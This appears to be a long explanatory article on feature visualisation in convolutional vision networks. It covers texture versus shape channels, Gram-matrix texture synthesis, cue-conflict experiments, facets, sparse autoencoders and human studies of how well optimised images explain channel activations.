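In VGG19, units that scored high on one index tended to score low on the other, particularly in block 3, although a unit can score high on both, as a complex cell would. The scores form a continuous range, with "texture" and "shape" at the ends and many channels in between. Shift invariance also tended to be lower in later layers. Cadena and colleagues stopped at the end of block 3, but if the trend continues, a texture-like channel image is even weaker evidence of a texture detector in block 4.

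ResNet-50 gave a different result from VGG19, although both learned the same task from the same photographs. In early layers with receptive fields of similar size, the images became less diverse at the 90% threshold, and almost no units were shift-invariant. Blends of two images still excited the units strongly. A channel whose image looks like texture is therefore even more likely to be a shape detector in ResNet-50 than in VGG19.

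### Comparing unit and channel images

The same comparison works for a single channel without the whole batch procedure. For block4_conv1, whose receptive field is 68 pixels wide, a suitable image size is 72×72 pixels. This gives a 9×9 grid of responses, and the central unit's field fits inside the image with two pixels to spare on each side. A 68-pixel image does not line up with any one unit's field because of VGG19's margins and pooling grid.

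1. Maximise the central unit on a 72×72 image, with a fixed norm, mild smoothing and no large random shifts. Repeat from several starting images.
2. Maximise the channel mean on an image of at least 144×144 pixels, with the same smoothing.
3. Cut 72×72 crops from the larger image and rescale each to the norm of the unit's image. Crops that start 5 pixels apart give 15×15 = 225 in total and cover every alignment with the 8-pixel pooling grid.
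4. Record the central unit's response to each crop. Divide the average and the highest response by the response to the unit's own image.

Rescaling prevents a crop from scoring higher just because it has more contrast. The highest response is useful alongside the average because an image can contain complete copies of a shape with unhelpful regions between them. Before rescaling, the edge filter from the striped example would have an average ratio of 0.5 and a highest ratio of 1.

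| Average ratio | Highest ratio | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The pattern works at almost any position, so the channel detects a texture |
| Low | High | The channel image contains separate copies of the unit's pattern |
| Low | Low | The channel image is a compromise that has lost the pattern, as with the circle and rays |

The ratio has no natural cutoff between high and low, so it helps to run the test on several channels of the same layer and on a network with random weights for comparison. A low ratio can also mean that the search on the larger image stopped too early. If restarting that search from tiled copies of the unit's image gives a higher channel mean, the first search was incomplete.

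The test cannot show how a channel behaves at the image border, because it uses a central unit. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) found VGG-19 channels from block3_conv1 onwards that respond strongly only along the border, possibly because of the network's zero padding.

### Textures made from VGG19's statistics

Gatys and colleagues were not studying single channels. They wanted to generate new samples of a texture from one example, and they used VGG-19 to describe the example. For each layer they computed a Gram matrix, with the entries

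$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk},$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of channel *i* at position *k*. Each entry measures how strongly two channels respond at the same places.

Suppose one channel has responses of 3, 0, 1 and 0 at four positions, and another has 2, 0, 0 and 1. Then $G_{11}$ = 10, $G_{22}$ = 5 and $G_{12}$ = 6. Rearranging the positions in the same way for both channels leaves these values unchanged. If we rearrange only the second channel's responses, to 0, 2, 0 and 1, the two channels never respond at the same position and $G_{12}$ falls to 0. The matrix therefore records which patterns occur together, but not where.

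Gatys and colleagues started from white noise and changed the pixels by gradient descent until the Gram matrices matched those of the example. Matching only the first layer gave an image close to noise. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer gave an image almost indistinguishable from the original texture, though very regular patterns such as brick walls sometimes failed. The method did not work when the VGG network had random weights.

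They also applied the method to an ordinary photograph. The new image kept small regions of the photograph intact but scrambled their overall arrangement, and the regions grew as they included later layers. A much simpler version, which matched only the average response of each channel in five layers (1,024 numbers), still produced what they call interesting textures. An image made by controlling channel averages is therefore likely to look like a texture, whatever the individual channels detect.

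The Gram matrix keeps only statistics of the channels' activations over the whole image. A circle detector contributes information about how many circles there are and what appears with them, even though each of its units is sensitive to position. Texture synthesis can therefore succeed even if many of the channels detect shapes.

Whether a channel carries texture or shape may also depend on how strongly it responds. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) compared textures made from VGG16 with and without the strongest responses in the Gram matrix, and concluded that the strongest responses carry the structure of parts while the weaker ones mainly carry texture. Since activation maximisation seeks strong responses, it may miss information about texture in a channel's weaker ones. The comparison relies on how the images look and does not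 sort individual channels into types.

Grouping textures by VGG-19's statistics also gives different groups from the ones people make. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used layers of 12 networks, including VGG-19, to compute Gram matrices for 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" and "woven". They grouped the images by the similarity of their matrices and measured how much the groups revealed about the human labels. Perfect agreement would have given about 5.5 bits of information. The best layer in any of the networks gave about 2.7.

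### Which cue decides the classification

Whether a network classifies photographs by texture or by shape is a separate question. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices from VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.7% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself. Gram matrices discard positions, so the task can be done nearly as well without them. But VGG-19's own fully connected layers receive each position separately, and the result does not show whether they use the arrangement.

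Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks classify images by shape or by texture. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, in 1,280 images covering 16 categories. They counted only the answers that matched the category of either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
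|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference for texture over shape depended on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for telling the classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape in 81% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

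"Shape" here means the contours of a whole object, but it means something else for a unit with a 24-pixel receptive field. Geirhos and colleagues also define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so many bottles side by side are a texture, although a single bottle is not. An image filled with copies of a detector's preferred shape is also a texture by this definition, which is another reason not to infer a channel's type from the look of its image.

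Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment. The texture in the combined images includes colours and pieces of contour. It also covers the background, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole image receives more evidence for the texture than for the shape. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking icons showing object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

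Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs instead of using conflicting cues. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture by smoothing fine detail while preserving edges, or removed the colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

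| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The pieces in the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them breaks up both object parts and any texture with larger elements. It also adds artificial edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge such artefacts and say that smoothing leaves some texture. They did not test a VGG network, the type that showed the strongest texture preference in the 2018 experiment.

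*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) objects to scoring by ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they chose the shape's class for only 4% of the 2018 images and the texture's class for 21%. Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate, clearly recognisable images for shape and texture. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images.

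The objection from Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, concerns the 2025 method. If shuffling destroys more of what distinguishes the categories than smoothing does, accuracy will fall further even in a network that relies equally on shape and texture. They estimate the damage from a fixed set of image measurements that does not involve the networks under test. With *J* for the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

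$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}} .$$

For example, if *J* falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from a smooth distortion of the image, which suggests that they rely more on texture. However, Jiang and colleagues used this distortion instead of shuffling, which may partly explain the reversal. Their blur also weakened edges, which belong to shape as well as texture.

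The evidence doesn't support a single answer for all networks and tests. Which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict is a different quantity from how much it relies on either cue in ordinary photographs, and both vary with training. Even a good measure of one would miss part of what people mean by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that, across 86 networks, the usual shape-versus-texture score did not fully explain sensitivity to the arrangement of a whole object.

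### Why one claim does not settle the other

Visualisations of object parts don't establish that a convolutional network recognises objects by shape. Geirhos and colleagues list them among the evidence for that older view. Suppose a channel responds only to wheels, and a classifier scores "car" by adding up the channel's responses at all positions. Three wheels scattered over a scrapyard then score higher than a car with two visible wheels, because the classifier ignores how the shapes detected by the channel fit together. Conversely, a classifier could use texture channels to recognise an object's outline, by checking where fur ends and grass begins.

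In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) examined the responses of a network's channels rather than its final answer. They made pairs of images showing the same object in different textures, and pairs showing different objects in the same texture. If a channel's responses to the two images in a pair correlate across many pairs, the channel carries information about what the images share, which is shape in the first set and texture in the second. From these correlations they estimated how much of each ResNet-50 stage represents shape and how much represents texture.

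| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape, ordinary training | Texture, ordinary training | Shape, repainted images | Texture, repainted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

Training on the repainted photographs changed the last two stages but left the first three almost as they were. So two networks with opposite preferences in the cue-conflict test can have much the same balance of shape and texture in their early and middle layers. Knowing a network's preference therefore doesn't help much in deciding what a channel in those layers detects.

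These shares are estimates for a whole stage, not counts of channels identified as shape or texture detectors. The calculation always gives each category a share above zero. Islam and colleagues define shape as an object's silhouette, so the channel with the circle and rays might not count as a shape channel, even though moving its pattern by a few pixels reduces a unit's response.

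## Finding what a single image leaves out

One run of gradient ascent produces one image, but a channel may respond strongly to several kinds of input, known as its facets. A classifier's "bell pepper" output, for example, has to respond to red and green peppers, alone or in heaps, whole or cut open.

A small example shows two ways a single image can mislead. Let *c* measure how much an image looks like a cat and *d* how much it looks like a car, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit's response is the larger of 5*c* and 4*d*, and the starting noise has *c* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.03. The two terms are 0.10 and 0.12, so gradient ascent increases only *d*. It produces a car, with a response of 4, although a cat would have reached 5. If the unit adds the two terms instead, both grow, and the image may combine pieces of cats and cars that never occur together in photographs.

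### Starting from different images

Repeating the ascent from new noise is easy but often finds nothing new. Most of Erhan and colleagues' nine starts led to the same pattern, and most of Cadena and colleagues' ordinary ascents for a simulated complex cell also agreed with one another. Agreement between a few runs doesn't rule out other facets. If 5% of random starts lead to a facet, nine runs will miss it 63% of the time, and 45 runs are needed for a 90% chance of finding it.

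Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune start from photographs instead. The method in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, which they tested on CaffeNet, has five steps:

1. Collect photographs that activate the unit. For a class output, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 images or patches that excite it most, out of 50,000 validation images.
2. Describe each photograph by the network's responses to it. For a class output, these are the 4,096 responses of the second fully connected layer. For a convolutional unit, they are the responses of all channels in its layer at its position.
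3. Compress each description to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together.
4. Divide the resulting map into ten clusters.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel, and start an ordinary ascent from this blurry average.

The images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. Those for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a cashier and a shop front. Units in the first two convolutional layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the images for a unit differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers they differed in the number and kind of objects. The researchers hand-picked the hidden units they show, so these examples can't show how common this variety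 is.

The starting image influences the result. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of two photographs from different clusters, the ascent usually ended in one facet or the other instead of a mixture. They suggest that an averaged photograph biases the search through its general colour layout. The finished image's colours and layout are therefore weaker evidence about the unit than the details the ascent added. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, and ten clusters produce ten images whether the unit has two facets or twenty.

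The method can also miss inputs that activate a unit. The "ostrich" output responded strongly to some photographs of leopards and lizards, but ascents that started from averages of non-ostrich photographs often still produced ostriches. One unit in the first fully connected layer responded to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, but ascent produced something like a turtle with goggles even when it started from faces or cars. For such a unit, the photographs show more variety than the optimised images.

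### Rewarding differences within a batch

*Feature Visualization* describes a method that needs no photographs. The program optimises several images together and adds a diversity term to the objective. For each image *a*, it computes the Gram matrix of a layer's channels, the same matrix that Gatys and colleagues used to describe textures, and writes its entries out as a single list $\mathbf{g}_a$. The term is

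$$C = -\sum_{a \neq b} \cos\theta_{ab}, \qquad \cos\theta_{ab} = \frac{\mathbf{g}_a\cdot\mathbf{g}_b}{\|\mathbf{g}_a\|\,\|\mathbf{g}_b\|},$$

where $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between the lists for images *a* and *b*. The cosine is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have no nonzero entries in common. The program maximises the sum of the channel's responses to all the images plus λ*C*, where λ sets the strength of the term.

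Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. In image A, both channels respond at the first position, with strengths 2 and 1. Its Gram matrix has entries 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the norm of this list is 5. The table compares A with four other images.

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Gram entries | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: A shifted | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 1 |
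| C: strengths swapped | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 0.64 |
| D: responses at separate positions | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 1 | 0.82 |
| E: channel 2 only | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.20 |

The pairwise cosines in a batch of A, B and C are 1, 0.64 and 0.64. The formula counts each pair twice, so the diversity term is −4.56. Replacing B with E changes the cosines to 0.64, 0.20 and 0.80, and the term rises to −3.28. The search would therefore select E over B as long as the channel's response to E is less than 1.28λ below its response to B.

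Gram matrices discard position, so the term cannot show whether a unit tolerates shifts, unlike Cadena and colleagues' distance measure. The right λ also depends on the channel, because the cosines lie between 0 and 1 for rectified responses, while the scale of a channel's responses is partly arbitrary. A λ that suits one channel may be too large for another, or too small to have a visible effect.

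The sum over pairs can also favour extremes. Suppose six Gram lists are spread evenly over the 90° between two perpendicular directions. Their 15 pairwise cosines add up to 10.4. If three lists point in one direction and three in the other, the cosines add up to only 6, so this batch scores as more diverse despite having only two distinct styles. A batch with repeats may therefore still be missing a facet.

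### Facets of one idea and mixtures of several

*Feature Visualization* uses GoogLeNet channels to show how a diverse batch can change the interpretation. For channel 143 of layer 4a, the ordinary image contains a pair of eyes and edges that all curve downwards, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Some images in the diverse batch have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards, but all of them have a fur texture. The photographs that activate the channel are broadly consistent with this reading, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

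Channel 97 of the same layer has four facets, all with curves, and channel 9 of layer 5a responds to several types of ball. In each case, one description covers all the images, so the fix is a broader label, such as "fur" instead of "dog head", or "balls" instead of one particular ball.

The diverse images for channel 55 of layer 4e show cats, foxes and cars, and it is hard to find a label broad enough to cover all three. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a similar case, a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars for no known common reason. Researchers call such neurons or channels polysemantic, and those with a single meaning monosemantic.

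The distinction depends on what people can recognise, because different inputs may share a feature that nobody has noticed. Nguyen and colleagues considered whether the turtle-and-goggles unit responds to anything underwater, to a round outline like that of goggles, or to several unrelated things. They used two methods that highlight the pixels responsible for a response, but neither settled the question. Drawing plain circles and measuring the unit's response would test the round-outline explanation more directly.

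The diversity term can create false facets. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure to make images differ can add unrelated artefacts, such as eyes. In the worked example, the search accepts a change that lowers the response if the gain in diversity is large enough, so an object may appear in one image only because the others lack it. To check, one can switch the term off and continue the ascent from that image to see whether the object survives, or paint over the object to match its surroundings and measure how much the response falls. Survival is weaker evidence than a fall in response, since the ascent may leave pixels unchanged where the gradient is small.

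The term also doesn't divide facets the way a person would. For example, the images for the ball channel don't cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Clustering photographs can produce more natural divisions but reveals less about inputs unlike those in the dataset.

### Directions in activation space

If a channel mixes unrelated ideas, a combination of channels may separate them. Here are two invented channels and their responses to three kinds of photograph:

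| | Cat | Car | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Channel 1 minus channel 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Channel 1 plus channel 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

One channel responds equally to photographs of cats and cars, and the other to photographs of buildings and cars. Subtracting the second channel's response from the first's gives a positive value only for cats, and the reverse subtraction gives one only for buildings. The sum of the two responses is highest for cars. Two channels can therefore represent three things, though with some overlap, since the sum also responds to cats and buildings. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks use such overlapping directions for interpretable features.

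A list of weights **v**, one per channel, defines a direction in activation space, the space of all possible combinations of responses. Maximising a direction requires only a small change to the objective:

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k v_k\, h_{i,j,k} .$$

If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the weighted sum is the ordinary channel mean. *Feature Visualization* adds a "black and white" channel to a "mosaic" channel and obtains a black-and-white mosaic. Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence, because one channel's responses may be much larger than another's. Dividing each channel's responses by their standard deviation on photographs first makes the weights easier to compare.

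Researchers have long disagreed about whether single channels are special among all these directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the held-out images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random combinations of units, using a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet. In both networks, the images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. But they judged this by eye, and people easily find common themes in small groups of pictures.

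Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They used photographs in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, they marked the areas with the strongest 0.5% of its responses. The score is the overlap between these areas and those labelled with a given concept, divided by the total area that either covers. If a channel marks 200 pixels, lamps cover 300 and 100 pixels are in both, the score is 100/400 = 0.25. They counted a channel as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and assigned each channel only its best-matching concept.

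They then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places, so that each of the 256 new directions was a weighted mixture of the original channels. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it and classify every photograph as before. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in the number of concepts with a detector in both networks it tested.

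The rectifier offers a likely explanation, because it acts on each channel separately. For example, one rotation turns the responses 1 and −1 into 1.41 and 0, which rectifying leaves unchanged. Rectifying first gives 1 and 0, which the same rotation turns into 0.71 and 0.71. The order changes the result, so in a network with rectifiers the channel directions are not equivalent to other directions. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on networks with and without an activation function (such as a rectifier) at the layer under study. Without one, rotation no longer reduced the interpretability of a modified ResNet-50 or a ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, but these versions also had far fewer interpretable channels before rotation.

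*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than channels. Bau and colleagues' score is stronger evidence for that difference than visual impressions are for random directions often being interpretable, although the score only covers concepts that people have labelled. Channels are therefore a better default than random directions. But random directions are a weak baseline, and these tests don't show whether carefully chosen directions would do better than channels.

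### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions without labels. Its encoder converts a layer's responses **h** into a list of feature values **z**, and its decoder uses **z** to produce a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_l |z_l| ,$$

where the second term favours reconstructions that use few features. The decoder assigns each feature a direction in activation space.

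In the two-channel example, a car photograph has responses of 4 and 4. With directions of length 1, the autoencoder could reconstruct these responses from 4 units of the cat direction (1, 0) and 4 of the building direction (0, 1), for a penalty of 8λ. With a separate car direction (0.71, 0.71), it would need only 5.66 units, for a penalty of 5.66λ. The penalty therefore encourages the autoencoder to represent cars as a separate feature.

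In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet's early layers. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors for orientations missing from the known family of curve channels, and split some polysemantic channels into features with more consistent meanings. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended this kind of analysis to layers 4a to 4e, using autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of features active. *PURE* (2024) instead splits a polysemantic neuron according to which parts of the network contribute to its response.

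Activation maximisation works on these features too. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18 adapted to ten easily distinguished classes. The autoencoder's input was the average response of each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. Its encoder is linear, so each feature value is a weighted sum of channel means plus a constant, and maximising a feature is the same as maximising a direction. Flovik made the images using L2 and total variation penalties and random transformations. For one feature, the starting noise turned first into round shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls.

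Flovik also tested what the features do by changing the classifier's final weights. To suppress a feature, he multiplied the weight on each channel *j* by max(0, 1 − α|*c*<sub>*j*</sub>|), where *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is the feature's decoder weight for that channel and α sets the strength. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other nine classes. Suppressing a "tower" feature, which both churches and column-shaped petrol pumps activated, lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, presumably because churches have other recognisable features.

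These edits show that the features matter to the classifier, but they don't test whether the optimised image depicts a feature correctly. ROME, an editing method that uses one example photograph and no autoencoder, suppressed a class about as well. The ten-class dataset is also an easy case, because a single feature dominated each class. With 100 classes, Flovik found more features shared between classes. His feature values can also be negative, and an image that maximises a feature shows only its positive side.

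### Changing a feature in a photograph

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) visualise a feature by starting from a photograph, changing the feature's strength inside the network, and converting the result back into an image. This doesn't require searching for the feature's maximum. They studied two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, with autoencoders that describe each image patch using 16,384 possible features, of which about 32 are active on average.

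If **h** is the network's representation of a patch, *z* the strength of the chosen feature and **w** its decoder direction, the altered representation is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,\mathbf{w} .$$

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, setting it to 1 leaves the patch unchanged, and setting it to 2 doubles the feature. The edit applies only to the patches where the feature is strongest. A separate decoder, trained to reconstruct images from such representations, then produces the picture.

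Comparing versions of an image in which a feature is weakened and strengthened can separate properties that usually occur together. Judging by the photographs that activated it most, one feature could have been responding to pale tail feathers, a certain tail pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which favours colour over pose or flight.

To test such explanations, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features per dataset and network, with five pairs of new photographs for each. The two photographs in a pair looked similar to the network overall but activated the feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, had to pick the one with the higher activation. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet:

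| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongest photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongest photographs and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Strongest and weakest photographs and reconstructions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding reconstructions to the strongest and weakest photographs improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, all except DINOv3 on ImageNet, but by at most 1.8 percentage points. On NABirds, adding the weakest photographs to the strongest ones raised it by 6.7 points. The test measures how useful the evidence is to one language model, which may differ from how useful it is to people.

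The reconstructions are not always accurate. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the network, the feature had changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. For features that describe the whole image, they combined the directions of many patch features and reached 87.0%. Changing the patches directly along the gradient worked less well for these features. The pictures broke down at low strengths, while the combined directions still produced gradual changes at higher ones.

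## Checking the reading against photographs

The main argument for optimised images over dataset examples, made in *Feature Visualization*, is that gradient ascent adds only what raises a channel's response, so it separates the causes of that response from "things that merely correlate with the causes". *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a channel that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most will probably show birds, so they will also contain beaks, claws, leaves and sky, and it is hard to tell which of these matters.

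Suppose a channel's response is 4*f*, where *f* is the amount of feathers in the image, and nine out of ten feathered things in the dataset have a visible beak. About eight of the nine photographs that activate the channel most will show a beak. If the response were 3*f* + *b* instead, where *b* is the amount of beak, the top photographs would look much the same. The optimised images would differ, because the gradient with respect to *b* is zero in the first case and positive in the second.

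High-frequency noise also raises a channel's response, so optimisation can find causes of the response that never occur in photographs. Regularisers reduce the noise but can reintroduce misleading correlations. *Feature Visualization* describes a trade-off in which weakly regularised images avoid these correlations but are less connected to how the network is used in practice, while stronger image models give realistic images that may include features that only occur alongside the cause. Dataset examples are at the realistic extreme of this range.

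If the claim is right, someone who has seen a channel's optimised images should be able to predict how the channel responds to new photographs and how its response changes when part of a photograph is covered. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict the responses of GoogLeNet channels. Each trial showed two new photographs, one with a very high channel mean and one with a very low one. Participants had to pick the one with the higher mean, so guessing would be right half the time. To help them choose, the standard version showed reference images at the sides of the screen, nine that strongly activated the channel and nine that produced very low activation. These were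 either optimised images, made with the settings from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs from the two extremes of activation among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with optimised images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). They were also more confident with photographs and, when right, about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

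The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and used 80 channels. It also varied the number of reference images.

| Reference images | Accuracy, optimised | Accuracy, photographs | Answers known, optimised | Answers known, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | 64% | 84% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | 44% | 82% |
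| One strongest, second experiment | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | 28% | 46% |

The last two columns roughly correct for guessing. If a participant knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice the accuracy minus 1. By this estimate, participants knew the answer in little more than a quarter of the trials with a single optimised image, which is what the 2021 program produces.

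Experts and lay participants did about equally well, so the use of lay participants is unlikely to explain why the score for optimised images fell from 82% to 72%. The different sample of channels may explain it better. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen channels with channels hand-picked for their clear images. Participants scored slightly higher on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Published examples may therefore be more representative than critics feared, at least for this task.

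The researchers made the task as easy as they could. In trials with nine strong references, the strong photograph in the pair ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, within the top 0.3%. The results therefore provide little evidence about moderate responses.

The task also doesn't require a participant to identify the cause. If a channel responds to feathers and all nine reference photographs show birds, a participant who chooses the new photograph with a bird will usually be right, even if they think the channel detects beaks. Features that appear together in the reference photographs also tend to appear together in the test photographs, whereas optimised images are supposed to leave out the features that don't cause the response. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is mainly meant to describe how a channel behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs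 to predict responses to other photographs, but it doesn't test the claim about causes.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about causes more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square filled with the average colour of the pixels it covered. They placed the square where it lowered the channel's response most in one copy, and where it left the response highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher response.

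If a channel responds to a dog's eyes, covering the dog's head in a photograph should lower the response far more than covering its tail. If the channel responds to grass instead, and the tail lies on grass, covering the tail should lower the response more.

The experiment covered 18 channels, one from each of two branches in nine layers. It involved 323 crowd workers and two experts, who were the paper's first two authors. The researchers compared five conditions, with 50 crowd workers in each:

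| Reference images | Accuracy of crowd workers |
|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs; five photographs with four optimised images; or nine photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for optimised images.) Every kind of reference image helped a little, and none was clearly better than the others. The experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

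Participants without reference images could beat chance because the photographs themselves contain clues. Always keeping the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was always covering the area whose pixels varied less. Participants who saw the optimised images did only about 4 points better than these simple rules, which require no knowledge of the channel.

Optimised images should have an advantage in this setting, but the experiment did not show one. The margins of error allow for a small advantage but make a large one unlikely for this method and these channels. Accuracy varied much more between channels than between kinds of reference image. One easy channel appeared to respond to yellow and black, which was visible in all the images. For one difficult channel, neither the reference images nor the photographs showed an obvious pattern. Participants also tended to do better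 when the channel's responses to the two covered copies differed more.

A square can isolate a cause only roughly, because it covers about 16% of a 224×224 image and may hide a dog's eyes, nose and fur together. When it does, a participant who knows that only the eyes matter has no advantage over one who thinks the whole face matters. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit how precisely a square can cover the important part.

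### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because with more units, each channel could mix fewer ideas. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with the two-photograph task on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about a million ImageNet photographs to 400 million images from the web.

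The study sampled 84 units per network and collected answers from 30 people for each unit. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network. Neither more weights nor more training data made the units easier to interpret, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet.

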